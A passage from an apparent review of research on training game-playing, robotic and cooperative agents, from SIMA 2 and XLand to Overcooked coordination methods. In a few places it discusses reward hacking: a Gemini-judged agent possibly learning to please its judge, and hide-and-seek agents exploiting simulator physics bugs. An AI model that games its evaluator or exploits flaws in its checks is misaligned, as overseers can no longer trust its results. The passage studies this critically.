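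The SIMA Team's results give some support to both sides. The team tested Gemini models with no gameplay training in ten virtual worlds. Despite considerable work on the prompts, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%. The models could rarely act on whatever they knew about the physical world. But some tasks allowed only a few seconds, so the scores depend on quick control as well as understanding. The team also trained Flash-Lite on gameplay, and the resulting agent did much better in unfamiliar games than an earlier agent that had learned language from scratch. An embodied agent may therefore get much of the knowledge it needs from text but still need practice to act on it.

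### XLand

Before such models were available, DeepMind tried to get general skills from variety alone. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D simulator in which a program generates both the world and the goals. The program lays out floors and ramps, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. Up to three players share each world. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

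Goals combine simple relations, such as being near something, seeing it or holding it. A player might have to hold a yellow sphere or put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About 200 possible relations can be combined into more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. An episode has 900 steps, and a player earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is met. The agent sees its own goal but not the reward or the other players' goals.

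To make sure the games ranged from cooperative to competitive, Stooke and colleagues calculated how often both players' goals are met at once. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Three of the possible outcomes reward at least one player, and one of these rewards both, so the game counts as one-third cooperative and two-thirds competitive. The measure is crude, because it rates this game as mostly competitive even though neither player has to get in the other's way.

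Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. The training program therefore ran the agent and a randomly acting policy ten times each on every proposed task, and kept the task only if it passed three tests:

- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent usually did better than the random policy.
- The random policy scored poorly.

Without this filter, the agents' 10th-percentile score across test tasks fell by about 65%. But like learnability, the filter rejects tasks the agent always fails, including any that would expose a shortcut.

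The researchers trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. To encourage exploration, they rewarded the first two generations for achieving a goal and then for undoing it. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks, and the researchers found that the remaining tasks were impossible. An agent only had to meet the goal for one step out of 900 to earn some reward, so this is a low bar. On 42 hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points.

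Some of the agent's behavior looked like experimenting. In one task, it had to place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for nearly a minute until it found an arrangement that worked, then left them alone. But it did not experiment on other players. In another task, it had to lead a player that always followed it onto a particular floor. It could have discovered that the player followed it by moving and watching the response, but it succeeded only after the researchers trained it on that task for about half an hour.

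Stooke and colleagues also tested cooperation between versions of the final agent saved at different points in training, which had never trained against each other. One test was a form of Chicken, a game in which each player does best by dominating a player that gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. As training went on, the agent cooperated more often with a copy of itself, but it tended to dominate versions from early in training. They suggest that cooperating with a less capable partner may be harder.

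### Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to its simulated worlds, such as "when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears". The team hid some or all of the rules from the agent, so it had to discover how each world worked. Adding the rules raised the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰.

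Their agent, AdA, played each task several times in a row. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory, so it could try combinations of objects in the first trial and apply what it learned to the next. As in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, any improvement during the test came from in-context learning.

The team compared uniform random sampling of tasks with a filter like XLand's and with prioritized level replay, which scored each task by estimated regret on the last trial. The filter and prioritized replay both did much better than random sampling, and prioritized replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also outperformed those trained on a pool of 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network.

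AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. One task that people could solve and AdA could not required using one object as a tool to move another. This was extremely rare in training, so even 25 billion tasks may leave out a skill that people find simple.

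The cooperative results are narrower, showing only coordination between copies of the agent. The team trained another version partly on two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal, so neither could gain by defecting. On 216 held-out tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better together than one copy with a partner that acted at random. With more trials, pairs learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall. The tests did not include unfamiliar skilled partners or partners with conflicting goals.

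### SIMA 2 and generated worlds

The SIMA Team built SIMA 2 from a Gemini model, which already contained a good deal of knowledge about the world. SIMA 2 receives a game as video and controls it with keys and mouse movements, as a person would. The researchers first trained the model to imitate recordings, mostly of people playing. They mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities, then used RL on tasks whose success a program could check. SIMA 2 therefore learned much of how to act from actions that other players chose.

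The team also developed a way for the agent to practice without human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model looks at the world and sets a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter can use the results to focus on weak skills.

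They tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of the earlier training, and in worlds created by Genie 3. Genie 3 is a neural network that generates a scene from a description or image and then produces new frames as the player presses keys. It can supply practice worlds without anyone programming them. But objects persist and actions have consistent consequences only to the extent that the network predicts them correctly.

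All the results below come from Google DeepMind's own tests.

| World | Result | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | About twice SIMA 1's success rate, close to experienced players | Programs and human raters |
| Minecraft, not used in training | Succeeded at 26 of 50 types of task, compared with 2 for SIMA 1 | The game's internal data |
| ASKA, before practice | More than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1 | A program that checks the screen |
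| ASKA, after practice on a fixed set of tasks | Passed every task, compared with less than a quarter before | Gemini |
| Generated natural scenes, after practice in urban ones | Improved on most tasks | Gemini |

The last two results are harder to interpret because Gemini supplied both the training reward and the final score. An agent could learn to make videos that Gemini rates highly without getting better at the tasks. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of attempts. They also ran a more independent check in ASKA, where people gave instructions to an agent that had practiced on Gemini's tasks. That agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. They report no similar check for the Genie 3 worlds, where most tasks involved finding and reaching an object.

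The results also do not show that acting in virtual worlds improves reasoning in general. After both stages of training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team describe the losses as minor, given how different gameplay is from Gemini's original training data. If embodied practice did improve the model's causal reasoning, the improvement did not show up in these scores.

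### Changing one cause at a time

A new game differs from an old one in so many ways that when an agent fails at the new one, researchers cannot tell why. CausalWorld allows finer comparisons. In this simulator, a robot with three fingers pushes, lifts and stacks blocks to fill a target shape. Its score is the fraction of the shape's volume that the blocks fill.

An experimenter can set almost any property of the world, including gravity, floor friction, the target shape, and the blocks' size, mass and color. Each property has two separate ranges of values, A for training and B for testing. An experimenter might train the robot with every property in range A, then test it with only block mass moved to range B. If the score falls, the policy depended on the masses used in training. Changing only color would show whether the policy had relied on appearance. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving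 the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 12 such tests that come with the benchmark.

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents on some of the simpler tasks and found that the curriculum affected which changes the agents could handle. This is a useful test of robustness, but weaker evidence of causal reasoning. A robot can cope with a heavier block by always gripping firmly, without working out how mass affects motion. Changing only the values also leaves the causal structure largely the same, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues changed which variables affected which. Testing causal learning in CausalWorld would require tasks where no single way of moving works for every mass and the robot has to handle the block to find out its mass.

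### From simulation to robots

Researchers can build the robot simulated in CausalWorld, so they can check whether a policy works outside the simulator. It may often fail, because reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns reward in training, even if that behavior depends on a mistake in the simulated physics.

Suppose a robot hand can turn a cube in two ways. A firm grip works 90% of the time, both in the simulator and in reality. Jamming a fingertip into a corner works 99% of the time in the simulator, which miscalculates contact, but never in reality. Training in the simulator will favor jamming. Agents trained to play hide-and-seek similarly exploited their simulator's physics.

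Domain randomization can remove some of these exploits. If designers vary the contact settings so that jamming works in only half the simulated worlds, its success rate drops to about 50%, and the firm grip becomes the better choice. As with other shortcuts, this works only if they vary the part of the simulator that contains the error.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used both better modeling and randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. When they sent the same commands to OpenAI's real and simulated hands, the two outer joints of the simulated fingers bent by about the same amount, but in the real fingers the one nearer the palm bent first. Correcting this and recalibrating the simulator improved performance significantly.

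Akkaya and colleagues also developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. Training can therefore start with an easier version of the task and get harder without anyone setting the whole range in advance. The control network had a memory, so it could use what happened during an attempt to adjust to the current conditions. They found signs that it did this on the real hand too. This resembles AdA's in-context learning, except that this network had to learn how a physical hand and cube behaved.

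The robot hand solved a Rubik's cube using a policy trained only in simulation. The policy learned to carry out the turns, while an existing program calculated their sequence. In some experiments, sensors inside the cube also measured the angles of its faces. The result shows that a difficult physical skill can transfer from simulation to a robot, at least when researchers measure and model that robot carefully, but not that goals or social behavior learned in simulation would transfer.

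Training in a wider variety of virtual worlds might reduce the need to model each robot separately. SIMA 2 could reach landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 scenes before practicing there, and the SIMA Team suggest that its skills may eventually extend to robots. But scenes that look realistic may not have realistic physics, and the team did not test the agent on a physical robot.

### Learning from experts in a shared world

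A learner that shares a world with other agents may be able to copy their discoveries instead of making every one itself. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tests this in Multi-Agent Craftax, where four agents gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters on a two-dimensional map. Each agent pursues its own list of 22 achievements and earns a reward of 1 for each, plus or minus a small amount for changes in health. The physics are much simpler than in XLand, but some achievements require long sequences of actions that an agent is unlikely to discover by chance.

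The researchers first trained experts, then placed a new learner among them. To separate the benefit of watching an expert from the benefit of using its tools, they made the experts invisible to some learners but kept the experts active in the world. They also tried adding a training task in which the learner predicted what nearby agents would do.

| What the learner could see | Average achievements | With the prediction task |
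|---|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 | Not tested |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |

To summarize the effect, they used a measure called cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

A_full is the learner's score when the experts are visible throughout, A_half when they are visible only at first, and A_solo when they are never visible. E is the experts' score. The A_half condition tests whether the learner keeps what it learned once the experts are out of sight. The result was −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues conclude that the learners gained nothing from watching.

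But the learners had little to gain from the experts, who averaged 15.84 achievements, only 0.40 more than a learner that could not see them. A learner that matched the experts in both conditions would have had a cultural transmission score of 0.025, well within the uncertainty. A fairer test would use experts that were much better than the learners.

In a separate experiment, four agents learned together from scratch. They reached about as many achievements as an agent training alone, but were more likely to reach some of the harder ones, such as collecting coal. A likely reason is that they used each other's tools. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. This supports the idea that other learners can improve an agent's environment, even without intending to cooperate, because a table that one agent builds for its own use stays there for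 others.

Rewarding cooperation directly, by having all four agents share their rewards, led to fewer achievements, probably because it was harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had helped. Agents also reached fewer achievements when they received a reward of 1 for attacking another agent and lost 0.5 for being attacked. This is weak evidence about competition in general, because the attack reward gave agents a reason to spend time on something other than achievements.

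Ye and colleagues suspected that agents learned little from each other because they rarely stayed close enough to watch. A bonus for staying together brought the agents closer, but they earned less reward from the game itself. Following another agent took time away from exploring and collecting materials, and the agents did not learn enough from watching to make up for it.

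## Competition and self-play as a source of harder tasks

While the agents in Multi-Agent Craftax made the world easier for each other by leaving tools behind, rivals make it harder, and much of the case for autocurricula depends on this pressure. If a pursuer learns to cut corners while chasing an evader, the evader's usual route stops working, its return falls, and ordinary RL pushes it to try other routes. Once it finds a better one, the pursuer has a new problem too, so both agents get new tasks that nobody had to design.

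When agents compete, each one only tries to increase its own reward, but its rivals keep changing, so it reaches situations it might never have seen otherwise, even without a curiosity reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation" in their 2019 paper on autocurricula. They also expect cooperation to create new problems. For example, a group that penalizes members for overusing a shared resource must then settle who takes on the burden of penalizing them.

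They think the supply of new problems can run out. In a game with few strategies, they expect learning to approach an equilibrium, where progress stops. In other games, players may keep cycling through the same strategies. Chess and Go have so many strategies that self-play seems to keep producing new ones. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, rediscovered opening patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations.

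### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) tested the idea with a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each team had one to three players, and the play area contained walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

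An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned a reward. After that, the hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 for going too far outside the play area and received no reward for using objects.

The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages.

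| New behavior | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp, get onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
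| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The hiders also learned to divide the work, often bringing one box each. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The gain is modest for two or three times as many players, although the number of boxes was limited.

Even with competition, the agents' progress depended on the design of the world. All six stages appeared even with one player per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. Without walls, agents reached four stages if team sizes varied and only two if each team had one player. Baker and colleagues also supplied the ramps, boxes and locks that made the strategies possible, and they thought this game would probably never produce a seventh stage.

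The last two stages depended on a quirk of the simulator. Agents could propel themselves without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grab the box and move it along too. The technology publisher Packt lists other exploits that OpenAI found. Some hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away forever. A long series of new strategies may therefore include many that are useless outside the simulator.

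### Whether the skills transferred

To find out what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five single-player tests with the same kinds of objects. They compared the results with those of agents that had no earlier training and agents that had trained on a curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

| Test | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
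| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Watch six boxes go behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slightly slower to reach it |

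In the counting test, the researchers trained only a small network to read the answer from the agent's memory, leaving the policy unchanged.

The shelter result is the most surprising because the hiders had built shelters for millions of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the hiders could move boxes precisely during the game but needed a lot more practice to use this skill elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the network had stored its skills tangled together, making them hard to reuse separately.

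They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, which suggests that competition had improved their memory. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. Counting ability was best in the first stage and then declined. Agents with more elaborate strategies therefore did not reliably have more general skills.

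Baker and colleagues also concluded that competition needs less guidance about what is worth exploring than curiosity does. When the curiosity reward counted only the positions of boxes, agents moved the boxes a lot, though without apparent purpose. When it counted everything an agent could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Random network distillation did only slightly better. But the rules of hide-and-seek also provide some guidance, since rewarding agents for staying out of sight in a world full of boxes makes shelters valuable.

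### Why agents train against a population

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains only against the latest copy of itself. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. Suppose the first version always plays rock. The next learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it every time, so its win rate suggests steady progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

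If the agent trains against all three earlier versions equally often, any move wins a third of its games, draws a third and loses a third. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, every move averages (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so the agent no longer has an incentive to repeat the cycle. If it faced only the latest version, which plays scissors, switching to rock would score 1.

In larger games, forgetting can also cause cycles. An agent that no longer meets an old strategy may lose the ability to beat it, so the old strategy can become useful again. According to Leibo and colleagues, this is why successful self-play programs usually keep a large and varied set of older opponents.

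Another solution is to train many different agents at once. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to capture each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each match took place on a new, randomly generated map, with teammates and opponents drawn from these 30 agents. The program tended to match players of similar skill, because agents learn little from a match whose winner is obvious in advance.

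A single result at the end of five minutes is also a very sparse reward, and agents trained on it alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let each agent give itself more frequent rewards by choosing how to weight the game's points, such as those for capturing a flag. The program periodically replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones and their weightings, so a weighting survived only if it helped its team win.

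The agents learned teamwork without any communication channel outside the game. During training, they learned to follow a teammate carrying the flag, but later stopped. By the end, they often defended their own base, and some waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, teams of two agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than teams of two people. In a separate study, two professional game testers practiced against the same pair of agents for 12 hours and won only 25% of their games. The agents reacted faster and aimed better than people, but they kept a higher win rate even when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

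The agents had also learned to play with changing teammates. In the tournament, people beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their estimated probability of winning was 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. However, a strong player can also win by making up for a weak partner, so the result is little evidence of how well the agents and people worked together.

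### Self-play and reasoning in language models

If competition builds general skills, a language model that plays games against itself might get better at other kinds of reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) tested this with three text games: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn Poker, a very small form of poker; and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

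Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win is weaker evidence of good play when the model went first. The training program therefore kept a running average b of the return R for each role in each game and trained the model on R − b. If a win is worth 1 and the first player averages 0.4, the second player averages −0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

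The next table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in training. For comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
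| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The large gains were all in base models, which have had little training in following instructions. Self-play may have taught them much of what ordinary instruction training teaches, such as how to reason through a problem and give a usable answer. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a policy that moved at random. Self-play raised its average win rate across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model with no training on these games won 57.6%.

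Models trained against random players collapsed, and models trained against Gemini or Mistral improved at first but stopped once they had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the model kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier copy. Liu and colleagues interpret this as continued learning, but a model that had stopped learning would also win about half, so the scores on the reasoning tests are better evidence of learning.

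They also had GPT-4.1 look for reasoning habits that appeared in both games and math. Late in training, models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of math solutions, but calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of math solutions. These results are consistent with habits carrying over from games to math, but don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

More recent results suggest that self-play accounts for less of the improvement. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SPIRAL procedure, but first had the model imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself. It compared this with imitating Qwen3-32B's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, testing four models on 13 benchmarks.

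| Model | Before | After imitating SPIRAL's games | After self-play as well | After imitating ordinary solutions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 53.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 61.8% |

Self-play added only 0.2 to 1.9 points once the model had learned from a stronger player. On Mistral-Nemo, the games did not help, while ordinary problems raised the score by more than ten points. SPIRAL started self-play without the imitation stage, so this is not an exact replication. Self-play may be more useful when no stronger model is available to imitate.

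Li and colleagues then had a language model write 26 new games, and checked each one by having another model program the same rules independently. With these games and a better way of estimating expected returns, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Variety also helped at the imitation stage, where the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23, using the same amount of training data. This supports the proposal's emphasis on varied worlds more than its emphasis on competition.

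### What competition rewards

In all these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help the other. Even SPIRAL's negotiation game rewards a model only for gaining more than its opponent, so a trade that benefits both players equally earns no more reward than making no trade.

Teammates in Capture the Flag share the reward for winning, so an agent that helps a teammate also helps itself. The results therefore show that agents can learn to coordinate, but not that they would pass up a chance to gain at a partner's expense. Competition between teams does not create that restraint, which matters in mixed-motive games, where players' interests only partly conflict.

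In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues rewarded two seekers for collecting food and penalized three hiders by the same amount. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while the third waited nearby. The third hider then brought a box to help trap the seekers, leaving its teammates room to get out. The hiders had learned to coordinate their movements closely, but they used this skill to imprison their rivals.

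## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

The hiders that trapped the seekers had trained together, so each could rely on what the others would do. An agent can't do this with an unfamiliar partner, whether a person or an agent from another training run. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without further training, and it can fail even when both partners have the same goal.

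Suppose two agents walk toward each other in a corridor wide enough for two. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up on the same side and collide. Each receives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for colliding.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

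If the other agent keeps left with probability p, keeping left scores p on average and keeping right scores 1 − p. If p happens to be 0.6 early in training, keeping left scores higher, so reinforcement learning makes both agents keep left more often, which raises p further, until they keep left every time. In a second run, p happens to be 0.4, and both agents learn to keep right. All four agents score perfectly with their training partners, but an agent from the first run will always collide with one from the second.

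Keeping left is a convention, like driving on one side of the road. If each training run is equally likely to settle on left or right, agents from two different runs will collide half the time. In a task with five such choices, two runs will agree on all of them one time in 32.

### Overcooked

Self-play works well in Go partly because an opponent that plays unexpectedly badly does no harm. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch where it gets 8 if both play well but 1 if its partner makes a mistake. They also cite agents that trained together on the card game Hanabi and came to use the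 hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would understand immediately.

Researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how well agents work with people. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup, so neither has a reason to defect, as with teammates in Capture the Flag.

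Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population that learned together. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two networks to imitate the players, each on a different half of the recordings. They trained a third type of agent with one network as its partner, then tested all three types with the other network.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to do as well as even a simple imitation of human play. The agents trained with a human imitation did much better. In a study with 60 people, these agents beat the other two types in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the rest. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

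Some of these habits were conventions like those in the corridor. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central counter, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go clockwise or everyone to go counterclockwise for any given part of the task. They kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot. When a person was filling the bottom pot, they would wait for that person to serve soup from the top one.

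### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people in every new kitchen is expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied group of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
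3. Freeze these 96 copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Separate training runs provide different conventions, and the earlier copies provide different levels of skill. The copies are frozen, so the new agent has to learn to adapt to them. Training all 32 agents together would not have the same effect, because agents that share a reward and repeatedly play together tend to settle on one way of playing.

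The next table shows the average number of soups delivered in an episode, depending on which copies the FCP agent trained with.

| Test partner | All three copies | Fully trained copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with weak partners helped a great deal, even when the test partner was fairly competent. Adding partners with different network designs did not improve results further. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agents scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a shared population, or with a model that imitated a person, and participants strongly preferred the FCP agents.

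Recognizing conventions may explain only part of such success. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi with 25 people in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi had trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, and it scored higher than an expert human partner. But of 5,000 situations with people, only 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. In the rest, an agent could not have chosen its move just by identifying the convention, so CoMeDi's practice in a wide range of situations probably helped too.

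### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another remedy in 2019, which was to train an agent in many kitchens. The agent might then have to learn more general ways of coordinating, which people would also use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), a method in which the agent trains only with a copy of itself but the environment changes every episode.

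They first tried it in a small grid with two green squares. Both agents lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares. In the fixed version, the squares are equally far from both agents. A perfect pair needs three steps to reach them and then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191. This is 95.5% of the 200 points it would earn if it started on the green squares.

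Self-play agents settled on rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and often failed with agents from other runs. FCP agents could adapt to a partner in the fixed grid but failed when the squares moved. CEC agents, which had trained on random positions and had never seen the fixed grid, scored 93.1% there with partners from other runs. A rule about which agent takes which square is of little use when the squares can be anywhere, so training with random positions may favor responding to the partner. Agents without memory never learned to earn a positive reward.

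The advantage shrank when Jha and colleagues added two pink squares that earned the same reward as the green ones, which doubled the number of good ways to coordinate. Changing the environment still helped, but CEC agents scored only 40% in the fixed grid, compared with 25% for FCP and 8% for self-play.

The Overcooked experiments used a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. In the five original kitchens, CEC agents did better with partners from other runs than FCP and self-play agents did, even though the CEC agents hadn't trained there and the others had. In 100 new kitchens, FCP agents scored zero. This test gave CEC an advantage, because each FCP agent had trained in a single kitchen. The new kitchens were also only partly new, since they had the same wall plans as the training kitchens, with the pots, onions and other objects in different positions.

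In a study with 80 people in two of the original kitchens, CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner's actions and teaches the agent to predict them. E3T had trained in those kitchens. But people rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC agents bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person can lower the score, especially if that person is playing badly.

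### Varying both

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen and the partner at the same time by combining CEC with E3T's noisy partners, but the average score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. In the same training time, the combined method reached only half of CEC's reward. They suspected that it needed a larger network and more steps.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work with a method they call Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), described in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The paper shares two authors with the CEC study.

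| Method | Training partner | Training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copy of itself | One |
| FCP | Many frozen agents | One |
| CEC | Copy of itself | Many |
| CECP | Many frozen agents | Many |

Training has two stages. In the first, several agents train separately by the CEC method, and the program saves early, middle and late copies of each. In the second, a new agent trains with these frozen copies, meeting them in many different kitchens. It maximizes

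average return − λ × prediction loss

The prediction loss measures how badly the agent predicts the next state of the game from its memory and its own action, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so the agent cannot predict it well without some idea of how its partner behaves. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners.

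Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only while both stand on the same one of two goals. They varied whether the goal positions and the partners were familiar or new.

| Goal positions | Partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | All methods did well |
| New | Familiar | CEC still did well, but self-play and FCP failed |
| Familiar | New | CEC did worse than with a familiar partner |
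| New | New | CEC scored about half as much as CECP, and self-play and FCP failed |

Varying the environment had therefore not prevented private conventions. Suppose the agents in one run always meet at the goal farther to the left, and those in another always meet at the upper one. Both rules work wherever the goals are, so moving the goals during training gives neither pair a reason to change. But if an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they will choose the same goal only when the left one is also the upper one, which happens about half the time. An agent that has practiced with both types of partner can instead watch where its partner is heading.

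In Overcooked, CECP scored higher than CEC and several methods that vary only the partner, both in the five original kitchens and in 100 new ones. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one round each with CECP and five other agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had the highest average score in both kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The result is stronger because FCP, CoMeDi and two other methods had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not. But the study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in 2025.

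In the original kitchens, CECP's training partners were about as varied as FCP's and less varied than CoMeDi's. They averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's, on a scale where zero means that all partners in a group would act alike in the same situation. The amount of variety among partners is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

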